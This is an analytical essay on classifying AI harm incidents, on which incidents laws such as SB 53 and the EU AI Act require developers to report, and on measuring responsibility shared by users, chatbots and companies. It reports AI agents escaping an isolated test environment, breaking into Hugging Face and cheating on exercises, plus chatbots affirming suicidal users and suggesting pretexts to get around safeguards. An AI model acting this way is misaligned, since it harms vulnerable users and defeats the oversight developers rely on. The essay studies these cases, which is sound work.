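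Any such study would have to account for agreement by chance, which is high because some codes are so common. Of the 988 incidents, 958 are coded "post-deployment". Two coders who picked codes at random in the same proportions as the database would agree on timing about 94% of the time, so 90% agreement on timing would be worse than chance. They would agree on entity 58% of the time and on intent 50% of the time.

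The OECD monitor's software writes a separate explanation for each article about an event, which happens to give some evidence of how consistent it is. Of the first 32 explanations in OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), nine use the word "malfunction". One of those nine uses the phrase "malfunction or misuse", which covers both sides of the lawsuit. Some of this variation is reasonable, since an article about OpenAI admitting shortcomings gives more reason to write "malfunction" than one about the family's grief. But whether a reader sees the event described as a malfunction depends on which explanation they open.

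Another explanation contradicts itself. In OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025), the explanation for a New York Post article links the deaths "directly" to the use of ChatGPT, but its next sentence says that this use led to them "indirectly". For the espionage campaign, according to one explanation in OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), Claude's hallucinations helped enable the attacks, but Anthropic reported that they hindered the attackers. The same entry includes three unrelated articles about political bias in Claude.

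People have classified some incidents by hand. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts 214 incidents with codes from a separate scheme for describing harm, and mentions a second scheme that records the technical causes of failures. The entries for these five cases have only the MIT codes.

### Which of these harms must a developer report?

Reporting laws also depend on definitions, but a company that misreads one can face a penalty. The espionage campaign and the Raine case are useful for testing these definitions because people directed the campaign, while the Raine family blames the chatbot's own answers. Both happened before some of the laws applied, so the test is how the definitions would treat the same events with a current model.

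California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
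- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

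The espionage campaign would probably not qualify. Nobody has reported deaths or losses on that scale, and the operators approved the main steps, which counts as human oversight. Nobody stole Claude's weights. Claude gave false reports, but to the attackers rather than to Anthropic.

The Raine case would probably not qualify either. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, so the family would have to argue that OpenAI had lost control of ChatGPT. The law does not define loss of control, but the phrase usually means that people can no longer direct or stop a system, and OpenAI could have ended the conversations at any time. The family would probably need a looser definition that includes a chatbot breaking its developer's rules.

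ChatGPT's reported advice to Jesse Van Rootselaar on avoiding OpenAI's moderation comes closer to the fourth category. But helping a user hide from the developer is not clearly the same as deceiving the developer, and a threat to a school would rarely meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, an exclusion that resembles OpenAI's defence in the FSU case.

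New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Amendments in 2026 largely aligned its definitions with California's, so both cases would probably fall outside it for the same reasons. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was broader and covered unauthorised use of a model and critical failures of its controls, if these gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Anthropic might have had to report the espionage campaign under that wording, because the attackers got past Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic called the operation a significant escalation.

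The EU AI Act has a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, gives them ten days to report a death and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks.

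Under the code, Anthropic would probably have to report a campaign like GTG-1002 if it hit organisations in the EU. The operators' bad intentions would not exempt Anthropic, because the definition covers harm to which a model contributed indirectly. OpenAI would also have to report a death like Adam's in an EU country if it established a causal link to its model or suspected one "with reasonable likelihood". OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, but reasonable suspicion requires less evidence than proof, and a company that had read chats like those in the family's complaint would struggle to claim it had no such suspicion.

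These reports will add little to the public databases, because California exempts them from its public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

### What this does to counts of misuse

The number of misuse incidents depends on which field one counts. Of the 988 incidents, 283 (29%) are in the MIT category for malicious actors and misuse, while 416 (42%) are coded "intentional". The intentional share was 51% in an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. The Tumbler Ridge attack is in neither group, although the attacker misused ChatGPT.

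A database can also count the same harm more than once. The AI Incident Database has one main entry for each of these five cases, whereas the OECD monitor has at least 11 entries for the same cases. Four of those are about the FSU shooting. They run from OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Aided Florida State University Shooter* (2026), published before the victims' families had sued, to OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026), published a month later. Counting entries would therefore treat developments in one legal dispute as separate attacks.

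Dates can also be misleading. The AI Incident Database dates the espionage campaign to 13 November 2025, when Anthropic published its findings, about two months after the company noticed the campaign. The database correctly dates the FSU shooting to April 2025, but editors didn't create the entry until May 2026, so a count of 2025 incidents made at the end of that year would have missed it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans. Part of this rise is probably real. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents, and they are very useful to fraudsters. But AI companies also began publishing regular reports on the misuse they had detected, which gave the databases a new source of intentional cases.

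Companies have good reasons to publish cases in which users misuse their models, since catching a hacker makes them look vigilant. The entry for GTG-1002 lists 34 reports, but nearly all of them trace back to Anthropic's announcement. Companies have few reasons to publish cases in which a chatbot harms its own user, and the public often learns of these only because a relative finds the conversations and goes to court.

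The way a company groups cases in its reports can also affect the incident count. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Code* page lists extortion campaigns, ransomware sales and North Korean schemes to obtain IT jobs as a single incident, number 1201, because Anthropic disclosed them together. GTG-1002 had its own report and is listed as a separate incident. If editors had opened an entry for each of the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic later studied, the misuse category would be nearly four times as large.

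## Can the user's share and the model's share be told apart?

If an incident database allows only one main cause, its coders must choose between the user and the chatbot. They can avoid that choice by answering six narrower questions. People who disagree about the main cause can still agree on what evidence would answer those questions.

1. Who introduced the harmful aim?
2. Did the model break its developer's behaviour rules or follow them?
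3. Who got round the safeguard?
4. Would another model have behaved differently with this user?
5. Would this model have behaved the same with an ordinary user?
6. Who else could have stopped it?

Most of questions 1 to 3 can be answered from the conversation and the rules in force at the time. Questions 4 and 5 need experiments, and question 6 needs records of what other people knew and could have done.

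### What the conversation can show

To find out who introduced the harmful aim, an investigator needs the whole conversation in order, plus any earlier ones the model could draw on through memory. The investigator also has to read past the first mention of that aim, because the model may develop what the user began. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes weeks of exchanges about a homemade gun part. Jesse Van Rootselaar started the project and brought the problem to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT compared the part to one in a firearm, asked what kind of gun it was for and offered to work out an improvement.

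In Stein-Erik Soelberg's case, the exchange about the blinking printer does not show whether he or ChatGPT first cast suspicion on his mother. *ChatGPT Will Watch You Die*, a commentary on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes another exchange in which Soelberg himself accused her of drugging him through his car's vents, and ChatGPT replied that it believed him. The account is secondhand and gives no dates, so it does not establish which suspicion came first.

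Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. *'You're not rushing. You're just ready'* (Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, 2025) reports on nearly 70 pages of his last conversation with ChatGPT and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. On his last night he wrote about preparations he had already made, so that conversation cannot show how he came to want to die. His parents, who are suing OpenAI, say that ChatGPT encouraged him to ignore his family as his depression deepened. The earlier pages would be the place to check this claim. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

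In most of these cases, the user seems to have raised the dangerous subject. That may support calling the case misuse, but it does not clear the model, because developers build safeguards for people who already have a dangerous aim.

To decide whether the model broke the company's rules, an investigator needs the rules in force on the day of the conversation and any unpublished instructions the company had given the model. An answer that broke these rules or instructions was a malfunction. The rules can also conflict, as when OpenAI told ChatGPT to assume good intentions but to refuse anyone who showed illicit intent.

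A company's internal messages may help settle what it intended. According to the same commentary, which cites the New York Times, OpenAI executives acknowledged in an internal message that safety features "did not work as intended" in Adam Raine's case. This would be strong evidence of a malfunction. But the commentary dates the message to 11 April, the day Adam died, when OpenAI is unlikely to have known about his conversations. Anyone relying on this account should first check the original.

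The answer to the question about the safeguard depends on who first proposed the pretext, whether the user had asked for one, and what information the model already had that contradicted it. The hackers in the espionage campaign apparently came up with their own pretext, whereas ChatGPT suggested one to Adam and reportedly to Van Rootselaar. CityNews quotes ChatGPT as telling her, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it."

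Shamblin apparently needed no pretext, so OpenAI cannot blame him for getting around a safeguard. He wrote openly about what he was going to do, and ChatGPT mostly affirmed it, at one point writing, "I'm not here to stop you." It first gave him a crisis line number after about four and a half hours.

### What rerunning the model can show

Researchers can test whether another model would have behaved differently by giving several models the same conversation and comparing the replies, as Moore, Mock and colleagues did with delusional users. If other models refuse, the user's messages did not make the harmful reply inevitable. The model in question may still be at fault even if they all comply, because companies may train their models in similar ways that give them the same weakness. Researchers also need to test each model several times, since its replies to the same message may vary.

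To test the model with ordinary users, researchers need conversations that resemble the original but leave out what was unusual about the person. In the delusion cases, if the model flattered everyone, that would point to its training. If it flattered only Allan Brooks, researchers would look more closely at how he wrote to it.

In the Florida State University (FSU) case, testing might show that remarks like Phoenix Ikner's made no difference to how readily ChatGPT answered questions about a shotgun. Vandana Joshi could use that result to argue that ChatGPT had ignored the warnings, and OpenAI could use it to argue that ChatGPT had given him the same facts as anyone else.

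Outsiders can rarely run these tests properly. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says independent investigators of a serious incident would need to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A more thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data to study how they influence the model's behaviour.

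A family with a relative's chat logs has only some of this, and OpenAI may be the only party that can reconstruct the product Adam or Brooks used.

### Who knew enough to intervene

Answering the last question requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as police files, school records and the company's review notes. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police about Van Rootselaar. Police had visited her family's home several times over mental health concerns. She had also used the games platform Roblox to simulate a massacre in a shopping mall.

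None of this shows that any of them could have stopped her. The police may have seen no sign during their visits that an attack was coming, and someone at Roblox who saw the game might have found it only tasteless. An investigator has to ask what each party knew, what it could have done, and how it usually responded to such warnings. Police records of how officers handled similar reports would help show whether a call from OpenAI would have made a difference.

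### A measure of responsibility

The six answers describe each party's part but do not give a number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer one for a narrower matter, namely how far an outcome depended on a particular fact. They call it the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If the outcome already depends on it, k is 0 and the degree is 1. A fact that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

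Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, any one of his supporters could have reversed the result, so each has a degree of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one voter could reverse the result, so each has a degree of 1/6.

If an attacker needs one piece of information that a chatbot and a web page can each supply, the measure's result depends on whether he read the page.

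| What happened | Attacker's decision | Chatbot's answer | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| He used both, and either would have been enough | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The page existed, but he never opened it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both versions the attacker's degree is 1, because the attack depends on his decision with no other change needed. If he used both sources, removing the chatbot's answer would not prevent the attack, because he has also read the page. The attack depends on the chatbot's answer only if we also suppose that he had not read the page. That is one change, so k is 1 and the chatbot's degree is 1/2.

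If he never opened the page, it contributed nothing to the attack. Without the chatbot's answer, he would have lacked the information and the attack would not have happened. No other fact has to change for that to be true, so k is 0 and the chatbot's degree is 1.

### What this does to the "available elsewhere" defence

A company that says its chatbot's answer was available elsewhere is often describing the second version. A page with the same information existed, but there may be no evidence that the attacker read it. The company can object that he would have opened the page if the chatbot had refused. If so, the chatbot's answer was not a but-for cause of the harm, but it can still have a degree of responsibility.

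Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem using two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. To give Suzy a degree of 1, we have to imagine that she does not throw and that Billy, who never misses, fails to hit the bottle. Chockler and Halpern concede that this may be unreasonable to imagine. If we rule it out, we have to suppose that Billy does not throw either, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

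The chatbot's degree likewise falls to 1/2 if the attacker would certainly have turned to the page after a refusal. So the defence can reduce the chatbot's share in this example but cannot remove it, because the attacker used the chatbot's answer.

In the FSU case, Ikner's browsing history would help show which version applies. If Joshi is right that the shotgun did not fire, ChatGPT's last answer has a degree of 0 for the deaths, regardless of whether the information was available elsewhere. Its earlier answers about the handgun could still have a higher degree if Ikner needed and used them.

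A later definition of cause would help the company in one respect. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows other facts to be held fixed, but not changed, when testing whether something is a cause. If the attacker used both sources, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are. If he never opened the page, the chatbot's answer still counts as a cause. Halpern adds that he knows of no convincing way to prove that any one definition is right.

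In another of his examples, one company puts 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another puts in 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it took 50, only the two together are a cause. If it took 80, only the larger polluter is a cause, though Halpern notes that the law would typically count the smaller one too.

Something similar could arise in the Tumbler Ridge case. Prosecutors accuse James Cody Bryant of helping the shooter, which he denies. If he did help, and his help alone was enough while ChatGPT's was not, the revised definition could leave ChatGPT out.

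*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the original approach with the NESS test, a legal test for handling several sufficient causes. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. If the attacker used both the chatbot's answer and the page, each counts as a cause, because his decision and the answer form one sufficient set, and his decision and the page form another.

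### Why the shares need not add up to one

If the attacker used both sources, the degrees add up to 2. In the 6–5 election, the six winning voters have a total of 6. Each degree measures how close one fact came to being decisive, so several facts can each have a degree of 1. Giving the chatbot a higher degree therefore doesn't lower the attacker's, which is 1 in both versions. A jury's percentages work differently because they divide a fixed amount of fault or damages.

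The same is true of people who could have prevented a harm. Suppose a report from OpenAI would have led the police to stop Van Rootselaar, and the police could also have stopped her without one. The attack then depended on both OpenAI's failure to report and the police's failure to stop her, so each has a degree of 1. Finding more people who could have stopped her would not reduce anyone's degree.

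People do not always divide causation into shares of a fixed total either. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people in the United Kingdom and the United States judge a fictional theft from bank accounts. Participants rated separately, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI system had each caused the loss. When the user had ordered the AI to hack the accounts, the user got an average of 82 and the AI 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the user got 51 and the AI 80. Both pairs add up to well over 100.

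But the formula's result depends on how someone divides up the facts. If the attacker also read ten web pages, each sufficient on its own, the chatbot's degree is 1/11 when each page counts as a separate fact and 1/2 when "he searched the web" counts as one. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the choice may not be obvious. They also deliberately leave out intentions, so a murderer and a chatbot can both have a degree of 1 without being equally culpable.

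### Taking account of what each party knew

Chockler and Halpern use a second measure, the degree of blame, to account for what someone knew before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

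This can be applied to a chatbot using invented figures, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask how to load a shotgun is about to attack someone, and that the attack would depend on the answer. The degree of blame for answering is then 1/10,000. Suppose the same is true of one in 20 people who ask after writing that they are suicidal and asking how many victims attract attention. The degree of blame is then 1/20, which is 500 times higher. This expresses Joshi's argument in numbers.

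A developer has to consider everyone who asks. If a million people ask the shotgun question, 100 of them would be attackers by these figures. The developer can foresee that some people will misuse the answer, even though any one asker is very unlikely to. It has to weigh that misuse against the answer's usefulness to the other 999,900, which the measure leaves out.

Blame can depend more on what someone should have known than on what they did know. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 given what he knew, but a lawyer could argue that he should have known the danger and checked. A plaintiff could make the same argument against OpenAI if it could have connected Van Rootselaar's two accounts but didn't.

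### The cases relabelled

The table gives the best-supported alternative label for each main case. The alternative often applies alongside the original label.

| Case | Label given | Best alternative label | Fact that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Anthropic: misuse | Malfunction as well | Whether any single session contained enough to contradict the cover story |
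| Adam Raine | Parents: defective design. OpenAI: misuse | Malfunction | How many dangerous answers followed open rather than disguised requests |
| Sewell Setzer | Mother: defective product | Intended design that was unsafe for a child | How the company meant its characters to respond to talk of suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | Parents: unsafe design | Malfunction | Whether the affirming replies broke the rules in force |
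| Bowen Wan | Parents: unlicensed medical practice, among other claims | Malfunction | Whether the rules allowed a plan to stop a prescribed drug without a doctor |
| Mathias Habib | Parents: ChatGPT led him to despair | Malfunction, on a subject he had raised | Whose messages turned the conversation from the book to death |
| Allan Brooks | Brooks: defective design | Misalignment in the broad sense | Whether training had rewarded that version for agreeing |
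| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Mother's estate: defective product | Malfunction that worsened an existing illness | Whether he or ChatGPT first suspected his mother |
| Alex Taylor | Press: "AI psychosis" | Malfunction that worsened an existing illness | Whether ChatGPT had fed his belief before he threatened violence |
| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | Lawyers: "AI-induced psychosis" | Malfunction that intensified an existing belief | Whether the symptoms began before the long conversations |
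| Las Vegas explosion | Sheriff: an attacker's use of ChatGPT | Malfunction as well as misuse | Whether ChatGPT gave warnings instead of practical help or along with it |
| Palm Springs bombing | Investigators: an attacker's use of AI | Malfunction as well as misuse | Which program he used and how it answered |
| FSU shooting | OpenAI: a crime for which ChatGPT is not responsible | Malfunction as well as misuse | Whether ChatGPT could draw on the earlier warnings when it explained the guns |
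| Tumbler Ridge shooting | OpenAI: misuse. Plaintiffs: defective product and negligence | Misuse, malfunction and a lapse by the company | The full exchange about the ban, and what the reviewers wrote in June 2025 |
| Doe's alleged stalker | Doe: ChatGPT fed his delusions | Misuse as well | Whether he used ChatGPT to harass her |
| James Gates | Gates: ChatGPT planned his poisoning | No harm from the answers | Whether anyone acted on them |
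| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI: misalignment | A lapse by the developer as well | Whether ordinary safeguards would have stopped the same models |

### A harm with no hostile user

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set them hacking exercises in an isolated environment, and many of them looked outside it for ways to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned" with the assigned tasks and says that no human directed them. Their behavior fits the broad sense of misalignment, especially since OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar cheating. Some agents also put the group's aims ahead of their own task, which comes closer to the narrow sense than anything else in the table.

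But a lapse by the developer could also explain what happened. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed and failed to act on several warning signs. In later tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. So even without a hostile user, one still has to separate the model's part from the company's.

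### Can a model bear responsibility?

One objection to talking about a model's share is that a model cannot be responsible for anything. The Vancouver lawyer Michael Shapray told The Canadian Press that an AI can't be jailed.

The objection is right about punishment, but a model's share can simply mean how far the harm depended on what the model did. People mean the same kind of thing when they say faulty brakes caused a crash. Chockler and Halpern's measure also applies to parts of computer programs, which nobody considers guilty. If a program has three states that each satisfy a requirement, each state has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), which uses the measure to check computer systems, says the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

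Moral responsibility would also require that the model understood the plan and meant to help. The six questions can be answered without establishing either. The answers can show that ChatGPT suggested a pretext or ignored a warning, but a court would still have to decide which people or companies should be held accountable for that.

The public may not distinguish the two senses. Even when the user had ordered the theft, Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 47 out of 100, compared with 87 for the user. They also judged humans to be more of a cause than AI systems that had done the same thing.

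### Does naming the model protect the company or the user?

Another worry is that blaming the model lets a company or user escape responsibility. A company could present a chatbot's answer as the act of an independent machine (a defence that AB 316 bars in California), or an attacker could claim that the chatbot had encouraged him. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, holding the model more responsible does not require holding the human less responsible, but people may do so anyway. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw an AI system as having a mind blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

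Carro and Lagnado also tested what happened when the story included the developer. Participants considered the developer a major cause and rated the user as less of a cause than when the developer was left out, but they did not lower their rating of the AI. So naming the company may protect the user, at least in people's judgements.

A precise description reduces the risk. "ChatGPT wanted him to die" suggests that the model has a mind that could take the blame, while "ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests, answered this one" describes what the model did and names the company that trained it.

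OpenAI blamed its models' behaviour for the Hugging Face intrusion, but in the same account it admitted to weak safeguards and a slow response.

The experiments are only a rough guide to what a jury would do. Carro and Lagnado told their participants exactly what the user, the AI and the developer had done, but in most of these lawsuits the parties still dispute those facts.
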